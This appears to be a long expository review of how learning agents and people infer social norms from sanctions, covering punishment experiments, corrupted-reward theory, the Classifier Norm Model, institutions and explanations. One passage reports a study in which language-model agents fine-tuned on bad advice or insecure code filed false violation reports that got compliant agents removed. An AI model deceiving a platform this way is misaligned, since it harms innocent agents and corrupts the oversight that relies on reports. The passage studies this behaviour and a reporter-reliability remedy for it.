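An agent may punish an act that injured it, whether or not the group forbids the act. Suppose an injured neighbour retaliates with probability 0.3, in addition to any sanction it would give as an enforcer. It then punishes a forbidden act with probability 0.53 and a permitted one with probability 0.34. Its punishment multiplies the odds that a norm forbids the act by only 1.6, compared with 6.7 for a neighbour with no grievance. A learner that knows whom an act injured should therefore give more weight to punishment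 by bystanders.

*Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) compared the two types of punisher in groups of five learning agents that played the prisoner's dilemma. Under direct punishment, the two players could punish each other after each round. Under third-party punishment, agents outside the interaction could punish them. The environment's rules defined punishing a defector as just and punishing a cooperator as unjust. The punisher lost 10 points and its target lost 3, but the punisher got 12 points back if the punishment was just.

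With direct punishment, unjust punishment was widespread at first and discouraged cooperation. Just punishment began to spread after about 140 of the 2,000 episodes, and cooperation rose rapidly around episode 350. Eventually the agents punished only defectors. Third-party punishers were more accurate early on, and their groups reached higher levels of cooperation, but they never stopped punishing cooperators entirely. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest this was because cooperation spread so quickly that there were too few defectors left to learn from.

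The experiment therefore only partly supports the rule of trusting bystanders. Bystanders were the better guide early in training, but the players themselves were better later. A learner that estimated the rate of mistaken sanctions only once would have misjudged both groups.

The experiment is also weak evidence about motives. Dasgupta and Musolesi discuss research linking direct punishment with retribution, and warn that agents competing to be chosen as partners may punish rivals to damage their reputations. But the punishers in their experiment saw only the two players' latest moves, so they could not retaliate for an earlier punishment. They also chose mostly at random at the start of training, which could explain much of the early unjust punishment. Undeserved penalties can be common even when no agent holds a grudge, as happened among the berry foragers before they learned to direct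 punishment at violators.

Studies of people provide better evidence of retaliation. They often use a public-goods game, in which each member of a group decides how much to pay into a common fund that benefits everyone equally. Each member earns most by paying nothing, but everyone earns more if all pay than if none do. Some players punish others who contributed more than they themselves did, which researchers call anti-social punishment.

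Nicklisch and Wolff (2011) found no anti-social punishment in the first of several rounds of punishment. They conclude that such punishment in typical experiments is mostly "pre-emptive retaliation" against people the punisher expects a sanction from. If so, a generous contributor punished this way should not infer that the group disapproves of generosity.

They also found that people tended to hold others to the level of their own contribution, even though the norm was to contribute everything. The more money a player kept, the more likely they were to be punished, and this effect was much stronger once they contributed less than the potential punisher. A learner can use this pattern to predict each punisher's standard. A penalty from someone who contributes little suggests either that the punished player contributed very little or that the punisher had a motive other than enforcement.

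### Sanctioners with poor information

A well-meaning sanctioner will still punish the wrong agent if its information is bad. *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2011) studied this in long public-goods games. In the version with imperfect monitoring, a contributor had a 10% chance of appearing to the others as a free rider.

When players had accurate information, average payoffs rose steadily as the available punishment became more severe. When information was noisy, the relationship was U-shaped. Access to ordinary punishment significantly lowered payoffs, even in the long run, while very severe punishment brought them back to roughly the level of groups that could not punish, because the extra cooperation made up for the cost of punishing. *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni, 2010) found that players were very willing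 to punish even when their information about others' contributions was uncertain.

Such mistakes make up a larger share of sanctions as a group becomes more cooperative. If 80% of members contribute and 10% of contributors are mistaken for free riders, 29% of apparent free riders are contributors. If 95% contribute, the share rises to 66%. A newcomer to the second group that looked only at what punished members had done would see mostly contributors and might conclude that the group forbids contributing.

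The newcomer can avoid this error by comparing how often free riding and contributing are punished. If the group punishes everyone who appears to be a free rider, it punishes all free riders but only 10% of contributors. A sanction is therefore ten times as likely after free riding as after contributing, however many members contribute. To make the comparison, the newcomer has to count the unpunished contributors as well as the punished ones.

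Requiring several members to agree on a punishment can also help. In *Democratic Punishment in Public Good Games with Perfect and Imperfect Observability* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2015), groups decided by majority vote whether to punish a member. Voting led to more cooperation and higher payoffs than individual punishment did, whether information was accurate or noisy, mainly because it reduced anti-social punishment and so tied punishment more closely to what a member had contributed.

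A vote helps a learner when the voters judge independently. If three neighbours each react independently at the rates in the first row of the table, a majority of them would sanction a violation with probability 0.26 and a permitted act with probability 0.007. A majority sanction therefore multiplies the odds that the act was a violation by about 36. If all three rely on the same misleading report, they will make the same mistake and the vote adds nothing.

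These experiments measured cooperation and payoffs among people who knew the rules of the game. They did not test whether a newcomer could work out an unknown norm from noisy sanctions.

### Penalties on a whole group

A group that knows someone broke a rule, but not who, can punish everyone. *Cooperation through collective punishment and participation* (2023) studied this in a public-goods game where players saw total output exactly but received only noisy signals of individual contributions. The players could commit to collective punishment if cooperation fell below a target.

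A collective penalty removes most of the information about who was responsible. For example, eight foragers might each lose five points if any of them eats a purple berry. If each of the other seven eats one with probability 0.1, a forager that obeys the taboo is still penalized 52% of the time. Eating a purple berry raises the chance to 100% and increases its average loss by 2.4 points. If the others each break the taboo with probability 0.3, an obedient forager is penalized 92% of the time, and breaking the taboo increases its average loss by only 0.4 points. Since the berry is worth one point, the forager does better to eat it. Collective punishment is therefore least effective, and hardest to learn from, when violations are common.

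Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning have developed methods to isolate one agent's part in a shared reward. A *difference reward* compares the actual result with the result if that agent had done something else:

Dᵢ = G(all actions) − G(all actions, with agent i's action replaced by a default)

Here G is the whole group's reward. If only one forager ate a purple berry, G is −5 and would have been 0 without that act. The offender receives −5, and everyone else receives 0.

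*Counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients*, or COMA, uses a related comparison. During training, a central network estimates the value Q of the actions that all the agents took together. Instead of a fixed default, COMA averages over everything that agent i might have done under its current policy, while holding the others' actions constant:

Aᵢ = Q(s, all actions) − Σ πᵢ(b) Q(s, all actions, with agent i's action replaced by b)

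Suppose the forager eats purple berries half the time and the other foragers never eat them. The average is −2.5, so eating a purple berry receives −2.5 and leaving one receives +2.5. The method thus discourages the violation without penalising the seven innocent foragers.

Neither comparison identifies the offenders when two foragers eat purple berries at once. The group would have lost five points even if one of them had abstained, so each offender receives a difference reward of zero, and COMA also assigns them no blame. The problem disappears if the penalty grows with each violation. If the group loses five points for each purple berry, each offender's difference reward is −5 again.

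Both methods were designed for teams with a common reward, not for learning norms. They require knowing what every agent did and estimating what would have happened otherwise. Designers can provide both when they train a whole team, but a newcomer to an existing group may have neither. Like other causal methods, they identify whatever changed the penalty. If a forager led the sanctioner to the scene, the penalty would count against that forager too under a difference reward.

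### When more evidence does not help

The calculations with q and m assumed that the learner knew both rates. In practice it has to estimate them, which requires an assumption about how sanctions relate to norms. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proved a general form of this limit for rewards. In its model, each state has a true reward, but a corruption function may change it before the agent observes it. This error can be the same every time, so it doesn't necessarily average out as random noise does.

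They showed that if any true reward and any corruption are possible, no agent can guarantee good performance. Its worst-case regret, measured in true reward, is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs every world with a mirror image:

1. Take any world with true rewards r between 0 and 1, and construct another in which each true reward is 1 − r.
2. Choose the corruption in the second world so that the agent observes exactly the same rewards as in the first.
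3. The agent cannot tell the worlds apart, so it behaves in the same way in both.
4. Over t steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to t, so whatever it gains in one it loses in the other.

The same argument applies to sanctions if we treat the group's approval as the true reward. In one world, the group forbids purple berries and punishes those who eat them. In another, the group approves of eating them, and the same punishments are all mistaken. A forager that observes only its own penalties cannot tell these worlds apart, however many berries it eats.

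Limiting the number of errors does not solve the problem by itself. Everitt and colleagues considered environments in which only a few states are corrupt, most states offer a good reward and the agent can move about freely. If ten states might be corrupt, an agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones can still have an average regret as high as 0.9 per step, out of a maximum of 1. It learns about each state only by visiting it, so it has no other evidence that could expose a false reward. Similarly, the forager cannot tell a patch where a rival always attacks purple-berry eaters from one where eating purple berries is taboo.

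Everitt and colleagues propose limiting the damage by having the agent pick at random among the states whose observed reward is high enough, instead of always seeking the highest. Under the same favourable conditions, this keeps average regret to about 0.06 if at most 0.1% of states are corrupt. A forager could similarly vary its diet among the many berries that seem safe, but it would still not know which ones the group forbids.

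To learn the true rewards, the agent needs *decoupled* feedback, which is information about a state obtained from elsewhere. Everitt and colleagues proved that the agent can then learn every true reward in finite expected time if corruption affects at most q states and the agent can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. (Here q is a number of states, not the sanction rate used earlier.) For example, if two states may be corrupt, observing a reward from five states is enough, because at least three of the observations must be correct.

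Stories and a supervisor's evaluations can provide such information, because they can describe situations other than the one the agent is in. Watching an expert act is less reliable, since it mostly reveals the value of nearby states. The forager could get equivalent information by seeing agents elsewhere punished for eating purple berries, or by hearing others criticise someone for it. The guarantee holds only if most of the sources are right, so it fails if they all repeat the same false accusation.

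## Sanctions that are labelled as sanctions

A declared sanction comes with a label that identifies it as a sanction, and the learner receives this label separately from any loss of reward. If every agent in the group can observe the sanction, it is also a public sanction. Public sanctions give a newcomer evidence about places it has not visited and acts it has not tried. Vinitsky and colleagues built a learner, the *Classifier Norm Model*, around a record of such sanctions. Their study is one of the few direct tests of how useful such a record is.

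### The Classifier Norm Model

The model adds two parts to an ordinary reinforcement learner: a classifier that predicts what the group will punish, and a motive to punish accordingly. After each step, every agent receives the public list of sanctioning opportunities and their outcomes described earlier, and uses it as follows:

1. It trains its classifier, a neural network Ψ, to estimate from the potential punisher's view c how likely a punishment was.
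2. It applies the classifier to its own view. If the result is at least 0.5, it predicts that the group would disapprove of what it sees.
3. If it then zaps another agent, it receives a bonus α when the classifier predicted disapproval, and pays a cost β when it did not. If it does not zap, it receives and pays nothing.
4. Its policy takes the prediction as an input, so it can learn to zap when a bonus is available.

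The classifier learns by minimising the cross-entropy loss over the M opportunities on the list:

loss = (1/M) Σ [−z log Ψ(c) − (1 − z) log(1 − Ψ(c))]

Here z is 1 if a punishment followed and 0 if not. Suppose the classifier gives a scene a 0.8 probability of punishment. The loss is 0.22 if a punishment follows and 1.61 if not, so confident mistakes change the network most.

Most opportunities pass without a punishment, so a classifier trained on the raw list would rarely predict one. Suppose the group zaps free riders at 30% of opportunities and workers at 5%, with equally many opportunities of each type. The classifier would give free riders a probability of 0.3 and never predict disapproval. Vinitsky and colleagues drew separate samples of punishments and non-punishments and weighted the two samples equally. The classifier would then give free riders 0.67 and workers 0.20. It can therefore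 detect a norm that the group enforces only occasionally, even though the list counts every unpunished opportunity as approval.

The group starts without a norm. Agents zap one another more or less at random, and some types of behaviour happen to attract more zaps than others. The classifiers learn this pattern and the bonus strengthens it, which makes the pattern easier to learn. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect.

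### Two games and three ablations

They tested the model in two games. In *Allelopathic Harvest*, sixteen agents gather red, green and blue berries, and each colour grows faster when it makes up a larger share of the bushes. Half the agents prefer red and half prefer green. The group does better if it settles on one colour, but replanting bushes takes time that an agent could spend eating. In *Clean Up with Startup Problem*, apples grow only if the agents concentrate on cleaning one of two kinds of pollution. In both games, an agent takes on the colour of whatever it last planted or cleaned, and it can turn grey when it eats without working.

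Vinitsky and colleagues ran the berry game 20 times and the cleaning game 10 times. In both games, groups with the model earned more on average than groups of the same learners without it, even counting losses from punishment. The groups gained by punishing differently, since the number of zaps stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the cleaning game. Results varied widely between runs, and some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred.

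This comparison adds the public record, the classifier and the bonus together, so it cannot show how much the record contributes. Three ablations, each changing one part of the model, give more detail. The researchers ran them only in the cleaning game, with ten runs for each change.

In one ablation, each agent trained its classifier only on the sanctions it observed itself. Groups of these agents still earned more than the groups without the model, but less than the groups with a public record. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that agents with fewer examples learned a noisier version of the norm.

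In the full model, the classifier stops learning after 50 million steps in the cleaning game and 100 million in the berry game. In another ablation, it kept learning, and the group's return rose sharply and then quickly fell. Vinitsky and colleagues could not establish the cause but offer two possible explanations. Once free riding becomes rare, most of the remaining zaps may hit workers by accident, and the classifier may learn to classify work as disapproved. Alternatively, the network may forget how to classify free riding because it no longer receives examples of it. Stopping the classifier's learning avoids both problems, but it also prevents the classifier from learning a new norm if the group changes its standards.

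The final ablation lowered the bonus from 1 to 0.9 and the cost from 2 to 0.9. An apple is worth one point, so an agent could now profit from a zap that went against the classifier if the zap won it an apple. The group's return fell slightly but remained above the baseline.

### What the label and the colours contribute

Only zaps are labelled as sanctions, so an agent never mistakes a shortage of apples for disapproval. But the label can't separate sanctions from rivals' attacks over food, because agents in these games use the same beam for both. Pooling the zaps of many agents helps only if the attacks don't follow a pattern of their own.

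The colours let an agent judge from a single frame whether a neighbour is probably a free rider, because a grey neighbour has usually eaten without working. Without them, the agent would have to remember what the neighbour had been doing. The colours also make up for the missing name of the punished act.

The model helps an agent with its own compliance only indirectly, by making punishment more consistent. Vinitsky and colleagues found that, with the model, agents in the berry game faced stronger disapproval for departing from the group's established behaviour. The model's classifier classifies the scene in front of the agent, which contains other agents, and the bonus applies only to punishing them. An agent that has stopped planting therefore still has to learn from its own losses that this leads to zaps.

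Agents can misjudge each other when they all rely on a visible trace, as happened in an early version of the berry game. Once nearly all the bushes were the same colour, there was little left to replant. Agents that had done their share turned grey when they ate, and others mistook them for free riders. To avoid this, they learned to recolour berries rapidly, which maintained their appearance but did no useful work. Vinitsky and colleagues solved the problem by making the chance of turning grey depend on a colour's share of the bushes. If the leading colour covers 90% of them, an agent that eats a berry has only a 10% chance of losing its colour.

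### If the colours disappeared

Vinitsky and colleagues did not test late sanctions or offenders without a visible mark, so what follows is inferred from how the model works.

Suppose experienced foragers enforce the taboo on purple berries from memory. They punish 30% of violators, always 20 steps after the violation, and never punish anyone else. Half of the agents eat purple berries. Twenty steps later, 60% of these agents are near a bridge, compared with 30% of the others. The frame before each zap often shows the agent near the bridge, but never shows the berry. With punishments and non-punishments weighted equally, the classifier gives an agent near the bridge a 0.59 probability of disapproval, so it predicts disapproval.

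A newcomer with this classifier receives a bonus for zapping anyone near the bridge, although a third of the agents there have not eaten a purple berry. These zaps enter the public record, and other newcomers learn from them. Because the model defines the norm as whatever the group punishes, the mistake could eventually become a real norm against standing near the bridge.

If the violators' later positions were uninformative, the classifier would settle near 0.5 for every scene, and small random errors would determine whom the newcomer punished. In both cases, the newcomer would also have to connect its own penalties with acts 20 steps earlier, and the public record would not shorten this delay.

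Vinitsky and colleagues suggest extending the classifier to short video clips from before each sanction. A 10-step clip would miss the purple berry, while a 30-step clip would include it along with everything else the offender did, so the classifier would have to find the forbidden act by elimination. The public record would help a great deal here, because the newcomer could use sanctions on any agent instead of waiting for its own. But the clips show only what the sanctioner saw, so if the sanctioner learned of the violation from gossip, the forbidden act would not appear in the clip.

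### Feedback on each norm

One way to deal with delay is to have something other than the offended party check each norm as events unfold. Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti tried this in *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)* (2019) with a simulated robot that had to buy batteries in a store. They wrote the norms in advance as an *institution*, a set of roles, actions, objects and rules connecting them. For example, a buyer must pick up the goods before paying and must pay at the cash register. A program checked the robot's history and classed each norm as fulfilled, violated or neither.

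At first, the robot received a reward of one point only when it had fulfilled every norm. It learned the task in a store with three items, but with 13 items only one of ten runs succeeded within about 4 million steps (the paper calls them episodes in one place). The robot got no reward for a correct first action unless it also completed the rest of the sequence correctly.

Tomic and colleagues then made the task harder by requiring the robot to leave through the door after paying. This time they divided an additional point equally among the five norms and gave the robot each norm's share as soon as it fulfilled that norm. They stopped these rewards after any violation, because the robot might otherwise have broken one norm about the order of actions and collected only the points for the others. Its performance now improved steadily, although not every run came close to the best policy within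 4 million steps.

The robot received only numbers, with no labels to show which norm each one was for, so the improvement came from the timing of the feedback. The checking program needed the rules to send a reward at the right moment, but the robot did not.

In another version, Tomic and colleagues gave the robot details only of the objects that the norms concerned, which reduced its inputs from 162 numbers to 39. Almost every run in the 13-item store then succeeded, even though the robot was rewarded only at the end. Combining both methods gave the best results on the harder task. The reduced description also allowed the robot to transfer what it had learned to a factory yard, where it had to lift a box and take it to a disposal hatch. It succeeded in most episodes without further training, while robots that started from scratch in the yard failed.

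These results concern credit assignment in general, because no agent in the store sanctioned the robot and the designers supplied every norm. A newcomer that doesn't know the norms cannot run such a check. But if a sanction record contained the time of the violation, the newcomer could move each late penalty back to that step.

### What a sanction record could contain

The record in the Classifier Norm Model contains a source, a target, the source's view and the decision to punish or not. Other fields would also be useful, and the table shows which of the forager's four questions each possible field would help answer: whether a loss was a sanction, which action it was for, whose standard it expressed and whether the forager deserved it.

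| Field | Question it helps to answer | What the learner still has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Was it a sanction? | Everything else |
| Time of the act | Which action? | Which feature of the action mattered |
| Source | Whose standard? Was it deserved? | Whether others agree, and the source's motives |
| Target | Which action, if the target's conduct is known | What distinguishes the target from unpunished agents |
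| Action | Which action? Was it deserved? | When the same action is allowed |
| Rule | Which action? Whose standard? Was it deserved? | Whether the group really enforces the rule |

The time of the sanction is much less useful than the time of the act. In the earlier elimination example, with 24 possible acts and a period of 14 steps, about a dozen acts could still be the punished one after a single sanction. If the record gives the step of the violation, and the forager does one thing at each step, only one act is possible.

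The source is useful mainly in combination with other entries. By comparing sources, the forager can see whether the sanctions for eating yellow berries all come from one neighbour, and can give less weight to agents that often punish without good reason. Because an entry also includes the target and the action, anyone who watched the target can check the accusation against what they saw.

A learner that knows which action was punished must still work out the rule. If the group sanctions the forager for eating a purple berry beside the stream at dusk, the taboo could concern the colour, the place or the time of day. NormGym shows how hard this can be. Its red cross identifies the offender, the time and the move, and the learner keeps a list of the violations it has observed. Even so, the best language model that Li and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic, succeeded in only 55.3%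 of test episodes on familiar layouts. It succeeded in 69.4% when the norm depended only on where an agent went, but in 30.3% when the norm governed how agents shared limited resources. Norms of the second type can depend on an agent's social group or on which seats others have already taken.

Li and colleagues also found that the models' beliefs improved more after their own violations than after other agents' violations. This limits the value of making sanctions public, because a newcomer that learns mainly from its own violations gains little from a record of everyone's.

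Whoever issues a sanction could also fill in the rule or give a reason for it, making the entry an explanation. This would save the learner the most work, but only if the issuer fills in the entry honestly.

### Forged, missing and disputed labels

The Markov game with sanctions assumes common knowledge of which events are sanctions. Outside a simulation, agents may add false entries to the record, leave out real ones or disagree about what happened.

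Forgery does less damage when a record has more genuine entries. At the same punishment rates as before, a record with 1,000 opportunities to punish free riders and 1,000 to punish workers contains 300 zaps at free riders and 50 at workers. A forger would have to add 358 false zaps at workers, more than all the genuine zaps combined, to make the equally weighted classifier disapprove of work. With only 20 opportunities of each type, eight false entries would be enough. A group is most vulnerable while its record is short. If the classifiers stop learning at that point, the false norm stays in place even after someone exposes the forgery.

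Agents sometimes file false reports when they gain by it. Ye and Steinhardt let language-model agents report violations to a platform that removed every reported agent. All the agents knew the norms, but Ye and Steinhardt had trained half of them on bad advice or insecure code, which were unrelated to reporting. In simulated markets for social-media advertising and chatbot services, the agents with this training filed many false reports, and the platform removed compliant agents nearly as fast as violators. In a simulated fishery, the same models reported mostly real violations. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that the agents there had a selfish reason to be accurate, because removing those that overfished protected the stock for the rest.

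The most reliable remedy they found was to keep a score for each reporter. In the simple version, an agent with v confirmed and f rejected reports has a reliability of:

reliability = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

The platform adds up the reliability scores of everyone who reports an agent and investigates once the total passes a threshold. A new agent's score starts at 0.67 and falls to 0.4 after two rejected reports. But an agent that makes equal numbers of true and false reports can keep a score of about 0.5 indefinitely. Ye and Steinhardt therefore made each further false report count more heavily by replacing f, the number of rejected reports, with k(1 + 2 + … + f). If k is 3, two rejected reports lower a new agent's score to 0.17. This version came first or second among five mechanisms in 11 of 12 settings.

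A newcomer cannot calculate such scores alone, because it would have to know the norms to tell which reports were false. If the platform published the scores, the newcomer could use them to weight each entry in the record by its source. This use of the scores is untested, because Ye and Steinhardt measured which agents the platform removed, not whether anyone could learn a norm from the reports.

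Missing entries do little harm if they are missing at random. If half of all zaps appear in the record as approvals, the recorded punishment rate falls from 30% to 15% for free riders and from 5% to 2.5% for workers, so the rate for free riders is still six times as high. The ablation with private sanctions is consistent with this, since agents that saw only part of the record still learned something useful. Gaps do more harm when they mostly affect sanctions against one group. Suppose the group punishes free riders mostly by avoiding them, and the record captures only one in ten of these sanctions. The recorded rate for free riders is then 3%, below the 5% for workers, and the classifier learns the opposite of the norm.

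People may dispute a label, but each entry in the Markov game must count as either approval or disapproval. If one driver meant a honk as a warning and the other heard a rebuke, either entry misrepresents one driver's account. The record could store both accounts and learners could treat the event as weaker evidence, or the group could let one authority decide.

### Institutions that state the norm

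A *classification institution* is an authority, such as a chief, a court or a written code, that specifies for a group which behaviour is punishable. In software, designers can also build enforcement into the institution. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier *electronic institutions*, such as the AMELI system, which mediated agents' interactions and sanctioned violations as they happened. If only the system can issue sanctions, agents cannot forge them, though they may still find ways to interact outside the system.

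*Altared Environments*, by Trivedi, Chandak and colleagues, studies an institution that states the norm but leaves enforcement to the agents. Sixteen agents played a version of the berry game in which an "altar" in the middle of the map displayed the approved colour. An agent that stepped on the altar kept the colour in a memory slot. Every zap took ten points from its target. The agent that fired gained ten points if the target's colour was not the approved one, and lost ten if it was.

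A second condition kept the same payoffs but had no altar, so agents had to discover the rule from the rewards for zapping. A third had no rule, and zapping neither lowered nor raised the sanctioner's reward. The groups without a rule failed to agree on a colour. The groups in the other two conditions turned more than 95% of the bushes red, the approved colour, but those with the altar earned more throughout training. They also kept punishing free riders, while those with the hidden rule largely stopped sanctioning and tolerated more free riders.

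The altar shows agents whose standard applies, and lets them learn the norm without being punished for breaking it. However, the evidence that agents used it as a source of norms is incomplete. In the experiments in *Altared Environments*, the altar always displayed red, so agents could have learned to punish every other colour from the rewards alone, as agents with the hidden rule did. Changing the colour between episodes would show whether they had learned to follow the altar or only to prefer red.

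An agent may also meet several institutions that disagree. *Normative Modules* (2024) gave this problem to generative agents, which use a language model to decide what to do. The agent considers whether the community and each institution would criticise an action, and it learns to give more weight to the institution that the community follows. As the number of other agents grew, it learned to disobey an institution without authority. Even when norms are stated, a newcomer therefore still needs sanctions to find out which ones the group enforces.

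## Sanctions that come with an explanation

A sanctioner can also explain a sanction by naming the action it punished, the rule that the action broke, or the reason for the rule. For example, a neighbour that takes five points from the forager might say that the forager ate a purple berry, that nobody here eats purple berries, or that purple berries make people ill.

If the sanctioner names the punished action, the agent can identify it even when the sanction comes late, though a late sanction may still be too weak to deter the agent. In the earlier example with 24 possible acts, the forager needed about nine penalties to find the forbidden one by elimination. When the sanctioner names the act, the forager needs only one.

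Knowing which action was punished does little to help the forager in new situations, because the forager still has to work out the rule. Even if only the berry's colour, the place and the time of day could matter, alone or in combination, there are seven possible rules. An explanation that states the rule eliminates the other six and also covers actions the forager has never tried. This is why stating the norm could more than double GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate in NormGym, where the red cross already identified every offending move.

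A learner that knows the reason for a rule can extend the rule to cases it does not mention. A forager that knows purple berries are poisonous can work out that their juice is dangerous too. In the berry game of Köster and colleagues, agents with two taboos could not tell which one protected them from poison, and they could have if they had been given a reason. But a reason can also mislead a learner about what will be punished. If the forager removes the poison and eats the berries, the group may still punish it. This kind of explanation is also unavailable for silly rules, which have no protective purpose.

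### Telling people which action costs them

People often fail to work out which of their actions brings a loss, even when they have only two to choose from. In *Punishment insensitivity in humans is due to failures in instrumental contingency learning*, Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues (2021) gave 135 people a computer game in which they earned points by clicking on two planets. Clicking on one planet sometimes attracted a pirate ship that stole points. Only 43 participants learned to avoid that planet. The other 92 disliked the attacks just as much and knew which type of ship carried them out, but did not learn which planet attracted it.

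Rats show a similar split. *Punishment insensitivity emerges from impaired contingency detection* (Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Ma and colleagues, 2019) tested 48 rats that pressed two levers for food, one of which also brought shocks. Fifteen learned to avoid the punished lever. The other 33 pressed both levers somewhat less, although they feared the signal for the shock about as much as the first group did. They resemble the cautious forager that gives up both kinds of berry because it cannot tell which one the group forbids.

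Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A cognitive pathway to punishment insensitivity*, then tested whether an explanation would help. Participants first played two three-minute blocks without pirates, in which each click on either of two planets had a 50% chance of earning 100 points. In the next three blocks, each click on one of the planets also had a 20% chance of attracting a pirate ship, which took 20% of the participant's points six seconds after it appeared. Clicks on the other planet attracted harmless ships equally often. A message with a diagram then identified the planet that attracted pirates. Participants had to answer questions about the message correctly before playing a final block under the same rules.

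The researchers ran three versions of the experiment and sorted participants by their behaviour before and after the message.

| What varied | Participants | Learned from experience | Changed after the message | Persisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay between click and ship | 167 | 34 | 92 | 41 |
| Frequency of attacks | 143 | 37 | 60 | 46 |
| Frequency, at equal expected cost | 94 | 33 | 39 | 22 |

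Across the three versions, 300 people had not learned from experience. After reading the message, 191 of them began to avoid the punished planet, while the other 109 mostly kept clicking on it.

In the first experiment, the ship appeared 0, 1.5 or 3 seconds after the click. The delay made no detectable difference to how well people learned or to the effect of the message. This is weak evidence that delay is harmless, because even three seconds left time for only a few more clicks, and the ship always gave warning of the attack. A sanction that arrives hours later is a much harder case, and the experiment did not test whether an explanation would help there.

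The second experiment set the chance of attracting a ship at 10%, 20% or 40%. People who faced rarer attacks were less likely to learn from experience and more likely to persist after the message. But rarer attacks also took fewer points overall, so these participants had less to gain from changing. The third experiment removed this difference by comparing a 10% chance of losing 40% of one's points with a 40% chance of losing 10%. The average loss per click was 4% in both groups, but the people who faced rare, severe attacks still avoided the punished planet less and were more likely to persist.

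Surprisingly, rare attacks weakened the effect of the message. By Bayes' rule, someone who has seen few attacks has little evidence against the explanation and should accept it more readily. But rare attacks also provide less evidence to confirm it afterwards, and the final block lasted only three minutes.

The people who persisted had all passed the test on the message, so they could at least repeat the explanation. On average, they still blamed the harmless planet too much. Many corrected their beliefs but kept clicking as before. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues suggest that some may have discounted information that contradicted their own theory, or may not have noticed what they were giving up because they were still making modest gains. Inattention is a less likely cause, because the researchers had already excluded nearly half of the 775 participants for failing attention checks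 or answering implausibly fast.

None of these losses was a social sanction, since the pirates expressed no disapproval. The explanation also came after nine minutes, when participants could have already settled on their own theory. A sanctioner can give an explanation with the first sanction, which might make it more persuasive. But an offender may well distrust the agent that has just punished it, while participants had little reason to suspect the experimenters of lying.

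### Punishment as communication

Theories of how children learn social rules have often treated punishment as reinforcement, which works by making the act less rewarding. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, set out an alternative, in which a punishment is a signal about how the teacher wants the learner to behave. They described the two kinds of learner that a teacher might have in mind. A *reward-maximising* learner tries to collect as much positive feedback as it can. An *action-signalling* learner uses the feedback to infer the teacher's target policy π*, the behaviour that the teacher is trying to teach:

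P(π* | history) ∝ P(π*) × Π P(fᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ, π*)

Here fᵢ is the feedback that followed action aᵢ in state sᵢ, and Π multiplies the probabilities for every action so far.

Suppose a neighbour scolds the forager for eating a purple berry, and the scolding takes away half a point. A reward-maximising forager keeps eating purple berries, since each still brings a net gain of half a point. An action-signalling forager might expect the neighbour to scold it for 90% of wrong acts and 10% of right ones. After the scolding, it raises its odds that eating the berry was wrong ninefold, however small the penalty.

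To find out which kind of learner people have in mind, Ho and colleagues asked 39 participants to train virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without entering the garden. They saw each of the 24 possible moves on a grid of nine tiles and responded to it on a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats. A teacher who gives a treat for every step towards the house and only a mild scolding for every step back creates a *positive reward cycle*. A reward-maximising dog would walk back and forth forever to collect the treats, while an action-signalling dog would understand that it should go to the house.

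Of the 39 participants, 36 created at least one such cycle. On average, a dog that walked up the path and returned to the start through the garden earned a net 1.20 points, on a scale where the best treat was worth 1. The researchers repeated the experiment with 80 people to check whether the type of feedback mattered. Cycles were about equally common when people could give only physical rewards and punishments (36 of 40 people) and when they could give only praise and scolding (35 of 40). In further experiments, people showed the same tendency with a dog that improved over time and with algorithms that learned from their feedback.

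This is good evidence that people do not design their feedback for a reward maximiser, but their signals can still be hard to read. Only 15 of the 39 participants followed a pattern close to rewarding correct moves and punishing incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded the dog for any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction. Their praise apparently meant that the tile was allowed, so a learner would misunderstand them if it took the praise to mean that the move was correct. An explanation of the rule would remove this ambiguity.

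People who are punished also look for a message in the punishment, according to Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*. In four experiments, they found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates clearly, and sometimes prefer it. People also expect the offender to learn more when the punishment's intent is easy to infer. Mott and Solomon (2025) asked participants to predict how offenders would behave in future. Some offenders received a punishment directed at their action but believed it was directed at them as a person, or the reverse. Participants' predictions for these offenders followed what the offenders believed.

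Both sets of findings concern what people expect punishment to do, and those expectations can be wrong. Some participants persisted after reading about the pirates, so even a clear message may not change behaviour.

The evidence also does not show that people innately interpret punishment this way. *The cultural evolution of teaching* connects the communicative view with the theory of natural pedagogy, which holds that infants inherit a readiness to recognise teaching. It argues that the evidence for that theory is unsound. Ho and colleagues' experiments with adults do not depend on the theory, since adults could have learned to use punishment as a signal.

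### When the reason drops out

People often pass on a rule without the reason for it. Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols (2025), in *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, studied the consequences by passing information along chains of people. In one scenario, participants read about an island with two groups of creatures, the Hibbles and the Glerks, and learned that purple berries were poisonous to Glerks. They then wrote what a Glerk parent would tell a child. Each of the next participants saw only one of these summaries and wrote their own, and so on for four generations of about 90 people each. The first study included five such scenarios, with dangers that ranged from poison to tigers.

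Over the generations, more people wrote a *bare directive*, which gives no reason, such as "Don't eat the purple berries". Even a slight tendency to be brief would produce this trend, because people who never received the reason cannot pass it on. If everyone who knows the reason passes it on with probability 0.8, it survives four retellings 41% of the time.

People also came to see the act as forbidden, not just unwise, although nobody in the original story had forbidden anything or punished anyone. Before any retelling, average agreement that the act was forbidden was 3.48 on a six-point scale, just below the midpoint. By the fourth generation it had risen to 4.32, and agreement that offenders are punished had risen from 3.21 to 3.82.

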